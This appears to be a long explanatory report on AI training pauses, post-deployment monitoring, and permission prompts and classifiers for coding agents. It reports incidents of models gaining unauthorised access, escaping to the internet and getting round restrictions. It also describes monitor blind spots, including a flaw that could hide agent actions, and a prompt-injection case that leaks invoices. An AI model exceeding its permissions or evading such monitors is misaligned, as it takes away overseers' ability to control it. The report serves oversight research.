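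On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, which hadn't taken part in the break-in, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued some Astra training under the stricter rules. OpenAI didn't say in its posts who made these decisions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended them in public and told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as thezvi reports. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the government doesn't appear to have ordered the delay.

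Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Before the evaluations resumed, it added real-time monitoring, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to verify their environments before each evaluation. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review. Anthropic also says only that the company made these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

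On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It cut the training systems off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these models found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairs.

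Stopping a run is also faster now, though deciding to stop it still takes longer than the stop itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a central control that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each research project to have its own working stop button.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives Astra as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Astra was a finished product, at a later stage than the long-running model OpenAI had earlier withdrawn from employees, a withdrawal described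 in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### Making the case for continuing

These pauses came after something had gone wrong or a capability had alarmed staff. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring written evidence of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

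The proposal also gives more people the power to stop a run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The veto is a real change from a system in which leadership collectively accepts or rejects advice, but all of these people still work for the company that wants to finish the model.

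The guidelines also call for people to review training data by hand and for graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

Outsiders have started to check some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can examine checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems as their assessments require. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. He considers this weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal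 systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By 1 December, Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said no safety incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI proposed shared capability limits that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

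## How are released models monitored, and what reaches a person?

People use a released model in situations that its pre-release tests didn't anticipate, and the company has to find the ones that go badly without reading everything. There is no settled method for this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025, and the resulting report from the American standards agency, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for guidance on methods.

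### From a log entry to a new test

The company with the coding assistant logs each request, the version of the model that handled it, every tool call with its result, and what the user did next. The version is easy to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether a rise in errors began with an update. One program uses these logs to calculate quality metrics, such as the share of actions that users reject and the share of edits that they undo. Another looks for drift, meaning that this week's requests or answers differ from those of an earlier period. A monitor also reads the trajectories and flags some of them.

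Suppose a monitor flags 200 trajectories overnight. An analyst ranks them by how bad the harm could be, whether it can be undone, how many users it might affect and how confident the monitor is. She ranks a possible database deletion above a comment that was certainly rude. She opens the first trajectory and finds that the assistant ran a clean-up command in the wrong folder. She searches the logs for the same mistake and finds 14 more cases, all since Tuesday. The engineers go back to the previous version that afternoon, correct the fault over the following week and add the case to the tests that every new version must pass.

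The analyst investigates what the monitor flags, and the monitor works only from the software's logs. If the logs leave out the results of tool calls, a failed deletion looks the same as a successful one.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers build and check machine learning systems for live use. Several of the systems run their monitoring separately from the software that answers users, so that heavy statistical calculations don't slow the answers down. One security system, handling 2,300 requests a second, detected drift within 18 seconds, during which it could answer up to about 41,000 requests. The review found that few studies followed a system through long use, and that few explained how to assign responsibility to people or fit their decisions into the work.

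### How a working model goes wrong

A model can get worse while its servers run normally and nothing crashes. One cause is input drift, a change in what people ask. Say 5% of the coding assistant's requests involve COBOL, an old language that banks still use. Then a large bank signs up, and the share rises to 20%. A common measure of such a change is the population stability index:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

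COBOL contributes 0.15 × ln(4), or about 0.21. Everything else has fallen from 95% to 80% of requests, which adds 0.03, so the total is about 0.23. Analysts often treat 0.1 as worth checking and 0.25 as a large shift. But the index measures only how much the requests have changed, so the assistant may still handle COBOL well.

It doesn't identify the cause either. A sudden shift could come from a new customer or from a bug that garbles incoming text, and an engineer who retrains the model because of a bug wastes time. Nirujan and colleagues describe a method that traces a shift through a map of causes to distinguish faults inside the system from changes outside it. They also report that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, which makes people pay less attention to later alerts.

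A model's behaviour can change even when users' requests stay the same. After the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flattering, people presumably asked much the same things as before, so comparing requests would not have revealed the change. A company can detect such changes by running a fixed set of prompts every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Any difference beyond random variation must come from the model or the software around it. The set has to include prompts that elicit the changed behaviour, however, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

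Monitoring is hardest when ground truth is delayed, so that nobody can know whether an answer was right until much later. Suppose an assistant helps people with their tax returns in April, and the tax office queries the bad ones in November. For seven months, the company has only indirect signs of errors, such as complaints and corrections, and a confident wrong answer may produce neither. By November, the company may have replaced the model twice and deleted the conversations. It could find out sooner by paying an accountant to check a random sample in April.

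### Most alerts are false

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor checks them all. It misses 10% of the harmful conversations, so it catches 90. It also wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 999,900, which is about 4,000. The analysts therefore get about 4,090 alerts a day, of which about one in 45 is for a harmful conversation.

At five minutes each, these alerts take about 341 hours to review, a day's work for 43 people. The company could make the monitor stricter about what it flags. The last row of this table assumes that doing so cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 30%:

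| | Conversations to read | Harmful ones among them | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 83,000 |
| Monitor as above | about 4,090 | 90 | 341 |
| Stricter monitor | about 1,070 | 70 | 89 |

The stricter setting saves about 250 hours a day but misses another 20 harmful conversations. That may be acceptable if the harm is spam, but probably isn't if it is a plan to hurt someone. Another benefit of the stricter setting is that staff read fewer innocent conversations. With the first monitor, they read about 4,000 every day.

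In this example, lowering the false positive rate would help the analysts far more than lowering the miss rate. Halving the false positive rate would remove 2,000 alerts and save the analysts 167 hours, while a monitor that missed nothing would add ten alerts.

Ranking alerts matters most when there are too few people to read them all. A team of ten, with 80 working hours a day between them, can read 960 alerts. In random order, they will reach about 21 of the 90 real cases, but if a ranking puts 80% of the real cases among the first 960, they will reach 72. Nobody will read the other 18, and the team has no way of noticing that the ranking put them too low.

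### Reading at random

The analysts in this example would never learn that their monitor misses ten harmful conversations a day, because those conversations produce no alert. To find them, somebody has to read conversations that the monitor didn't flag. A random audit does this by sampling from all conversations or only the unflagged ones.

How much can a clean audit establish? If a share p of conversations are failures, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln(20), which is almost exactly 3. So if an auditor reads n random conversations and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

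upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean conversations, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

Even that isn't enough to check the monitor in the example. Its ten misses are among about 996,000 unflagged conversations, a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000. An audit of 30,000 of these would have about a 26% chance of including at least one miss. If the audit found nothing, the monitor could still be missing around 100 harmful conversations a day. To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a harmful one, which would take 25,000 hours.

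Random audits are much better than monitors at finding common faults that the monitors weren't designed to detect. If a chatbot gives outdated legal advice in 1% of its conversations, an auditor who reads 300 chosen at random will probably see an example, but a monitor for violence and fraud would not flag it.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If she notices only 80% of them, she needs 37,500 clean conversations for the same bound. The result applies only to the version she audited. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes did, has to either assume that each version resembles the last or start counting again.

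### Patterns without conversations

Developers can cover all the traffic without a person reading any of it by having a model summarise it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built for this, which was later used in the study of users' ratings described earlier. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst sees only the descriptions and the size of each group.

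Clio was cheap to run even in 2024, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, it put 94% in the right category.

Grouping conversations can expose abuse that no single conversation would. Clio found a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio normally hides the information staff needed to do this. In its safety runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

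Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's other monitors. They had a model score each conversation for how concerning it was, then looked for groups of conversations where this score disagreed with the monitors' flags. The monitors had wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. Because the researchers treated the model's score as correct, they couldn't have found mistakes that the model and the monitors both made.

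Clio's main weakness is detecting rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example were all about different things, they would be lost in larger groups or form groups below the minimum size.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside research groups. In spring 2026, three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

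Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how a model's descriptions of conversations can exaggerate harm. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and has no option for "nothing", the model will find something wrong in all of them. Its descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they were, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". An investigator who could read ten of those conversations would soon see the problem, but one who sees only a group's label and percentage might report a serious harm that barely exists. Anthropic strongly advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is, and it removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that faulty wording had made the descriptions misleading.

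The loss of detail does seem to protect privacy somewhat. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and couldn't, although it did link one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) is less reassuring, because the researchers recovered private details from invented medical chats in a local copy of the system.

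### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects clients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between appointments. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research, so this is largely the company's own account.

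Oversight of the coach has three layers, and the first comes before anyone uses it. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. They also wrote test conversations in which a second model plays the client. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medication than his doctor prescribed. A test of single questions and answers would miss this.

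The second layer works during the conversation. While one model writes the coach's reply, another checks the client's message for signs of danger. If the concern is moderate, the coach asks follow-up questions and offers resources. If the concern is serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, shows the client how to reach crisis services and alerts her therapist, who decides whether she can use the coach again.

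Grow Therapy tells therapists that nobody at the company monitors these conversations live. Therapists can normally read them afterwards, but if a client turns on private mode, her therapist receives only the messages that the safety model flags as a possible safety concern. The therapist won't see any concern that the model misses.

In the third layer, a separate model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinicians then review some of these, prioritizing safety events. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison.

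When the clinicians did this, they confirmed flagged conversations as low quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The scoring model was therefore much better than chance at directing their attention. But Scult and colleagues report only this ratio, and don't give the share of conversations that the model flagged or the share that the clinicians judged to be poor. How much the flags caught depends heavily on the first of these. If the model flags a share f of all conversations, then:

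share of low-quality conversations flagged = 4f / (4f + 1 − f)

If it flagged 20% of conversations, the flags would cover half of the low-quality ones, but if it flagged 5%, they would cover only 17%. Scult and colleagues say that the flags captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", which could be true, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it.

Smalley's *Building coach*, the company's engineering account, reports that the safety model correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns, but it doesn't explain how the company measured this or give a false positive rate. The company accepts some false alarms because it would rather occasionally frustrate a client than miss someone in danger.

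The clinical review found two faults, which the company fixed. One was that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, and a dashboard that counted alerts could easily have recorded these interruptions as successes. The company adjusted the threshold, and Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions fell without the system getting worse at detecting real danger.

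Reviewers also found that the coach was siding with clients in their conflicts with other people. The engineers found that it carried forward too much of the earlier conversation, so it gradually adopted the client's view of the argument. They shortened this memory, and the coach's score for avoiding sycophancy improved. A safety model that detects self-harm wouldn't have caught this problem, because the coach could side with a client even when nobody was in danger.

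Clinicians were also less likely to object to a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had stepped in. Often the system had moved the conversation somewhere more suitable by the time they read it. This is useful for ranking because a conversation nobody has dealt with should usually come before one a therapist already knows about.

The evidence that the coach helps people is weaker. A model rated clients' language as more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but there was no comparison group. People may feel better after writing about a problem to anyone, or because the coach agreed with their complaints about someone else. Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper, fairly describe such results as early signals rather than clinical proof.

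Twelve people could read all of the company's conversations, rather than a selection, if each took five minutes. The company's total works out at about 1,160 conversations a day, and Smalley's figures imply only about six messages in each. Scult and colleagues object that reviewers would stop noticing rare problems, so the number of hours isn't the main obstacle. If clinicians had to approve each reply before it went out, clients who wrote in the middle of the night would also have to wait for an answer.

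### A model that works for days

Most of these methods suit conversations, which are short enough to score one at a time. An agent that works alone for days is harder to monitor. OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work this way, and it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of employees then began using it for other work, under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got round it. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access to the model.

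Many existing controls checked one action at a time, which works badly over a long task. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder because it needs the list for a report, then make the folder public six hours later so that a colleague can open a chart. A monitor could reasonably allow either action by itself, so it has to check them together to detect that the customer list is now on the internet.

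OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The company turned the incidents into new tests, and found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. The company had also noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them. This probably helped with a different kind of failure, in which a model breaks a rule because it has lost track of it rather than because it is trying to get around it.

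To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small number of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying those same failures. OpenAI also points out that the model doesn't always repeat an action when put in the same situation again. A small test can also fail to reveal serious misses by chance. Even if there had been none in 50 independent cases, the upper bound on their rate would still have been 6%.

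In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and never ran. This was minor if severity means the damage an action did, but if it means the damage the action could have done, an analyst would want it much nearer the top of her queue.

OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This report covers only sessions under the new monitor, not the research runs that OpenAI was still not monitoring when its agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

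The first version of OpenAI's monitor interrupted people too often, and the company has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary pauses. The monitor alerts the user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished, whereas Grow Therapy alerts a therapist, who has little reason to hurry a client back to the coach. Users may call an alarm false because it is inconvenient, so if OpenAI adjusts the monitor to avoid the pauses they dismissed, it could remove some correct ones. It can guard against this by having someone with no stake in the task review a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

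## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks permission?

An approval prompt appears before an action runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent already at work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call such prompts the most common safeguard for agents. The prompts protect users only if the software asks about dangerous actions and users recognize the danger.

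### Which actions need permission

The program around the model decides when to ask for permission. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the program first checks the proposed action against deny rules, which block some actions outright, and then against allow rules, which let low-risk actions run. Any action that matches neither goes to the user for approval.

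Developers differ on which actions need permission. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. An agent must always get the user's consent to write anywhere else in the home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It also needs consent to submit a job, even if the user has turned off questions about routine commands.

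Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could reduce the number of prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or writing allow rules, or turn prompts off by switching to a bypass mode. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter saves clicks at little risk, but one that allows every Python command is much broader, because a Python program can delete a folder.

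Many users wrote broad allow rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. In its figures, 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so users saw no permission prompts in them unless they changed the setting.

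*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (at least six reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Without automatic approval, a session could involve hundreds of prompts, and this many routine questions lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

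### One dangerous command

To measure how often people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

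The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
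| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few difficult ones repeated across many sessions could produce the same pattern.

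People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and it fits older research on vigilance. But testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers who reached the fiftieth prompt and those who didn't. Anthropic doesn't say whether the study randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would rule this out.

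### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic ran the study to support a product change and published the results in the post announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. This is a good reason to look for choices in the study that could have favoured the classifier.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost little if the agent had deleted a database. A developer protecting her own work might read permission requests more carefully, and she would know which folders matter. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

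The dangerous command also differed from many real ones because it replaced the text of a prompt instead of arising from the agent's work. In real sessions, a dangerous action often looks like a sensible next step, so an artificial command may be easier to spot for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, and perhaps for an attentive person.

The average across the 1,053 testers has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is careful about one time in seven. If some people are reliably careful, a company could look for them when choosing reviewers.

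The published comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side rejected. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands and been useless. Separate tests, described below, suggest that Anthropic's classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, but those tests used an earlier version of it.

These problems could change the 13.6% considerably. It seems unlikely that they account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

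Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model check sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches to manual checks whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because more of them involve systems where a serious accident is possible.

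### When bad requests are common

Independent researchers have found people doing much better than Anthropic's testers, but in experiments where many of the requests were bad.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

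People approved 55% of the malicious requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43% when they saw its exact details, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. They approved 24% when a fourth version combined the facts in the log into a statement of what would happen, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This last improvement is uncertain because, after adjustment, the plausible range ran from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more.

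The extra information took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the statement of consequences. At 100 prompts a day, the log would take over an hour, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests when they had the extra information.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of them.

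A second group saw fewer prompts because a classifier had already allowed eight harmless actions. The classifier passed all seven excessive actions to the users, who still approved 46% of them. So even a classifier that flags every bad action may not prevent them all if a person makes the final decision.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan assigned some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

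Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Someone may be glad to have $12 travel insurance she didn't ask for, and 88% of the people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Approving a command that destroys data is harder to justify as a personal preference.

Neither study repeats Anthropic's experiment, but together they make the low figure easier to interpret:

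| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share of bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 in a session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 68% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The tasks and participants differed too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from rarity. But a developer's normal work is much closer to the conditions in the first row. In an experiment where half the requests are malicious, people soon learn that refusing is often correct.

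### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

The 97% approval rate is worrying because of the planted commands. By itself, it doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't mean they catch the dangerous ones. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different database.

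The difference does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and describes something the user cares about in ordinary language, while a command is usually one line of code among dozens or hundreds that day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command, which is the least informative format. The most informative formats are plans and diffs (the exact changes to a file).

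So people often can't judge a single command on its own. But a plan can't show mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. A developer might approve a plan to "remove old branches" (parallel copies of the code), and the agent might then delete her colleagues' branches. Reviewing the plan also wouldn't have revealed the raw invoices in the auditor's file, because the agent only went wrong halfway through.

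People may therefore do best by judging the plan at the start and then only the few later actions they can't undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask permission for about eight. However, a model made this estimate from limited context, and the product would have to recognise irreversible actions before they ran.

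The user's answer also needs more detail than yes or no. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try to do the same thing another way. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who has approved 20 similar commands may want the next one to run automatically or may be tired of being asked.

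### What experienced users do instead

Many users had moved away from approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check actions beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

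The higher interruption rate is only modest evidence that these users are catching dangerous actions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. People who go on to use it 750 times may also have worked differently from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

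Interviews suggest that people watch agents less closely than the interruptions might imply. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they supervise coding agents. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it run. Most never read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and some noticed trouble only from signs such as an unusually long run.

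The developers put more effort into planning and into reviewing finished code, but they took shortcuts in the review. Many assumed the agent had done what the agreed plan said. They also accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

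Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. They didn't need to watch a task that took a few minutes and was easy to check afterwards. Longer tasks don't seem to get more attention, though. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code usage data and found that the person was active for less than about a third of the time in 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest ones. The data don't show whether the person was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

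### The classifier that replaces most prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative for people who were turning off all prompts. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits later with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer unless one of the user's narrow allow rules covers them. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as those that allow all Python commands.

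The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If the user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the command, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

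It works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model considers the same information again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees and on invented attempts to leak data:

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
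| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

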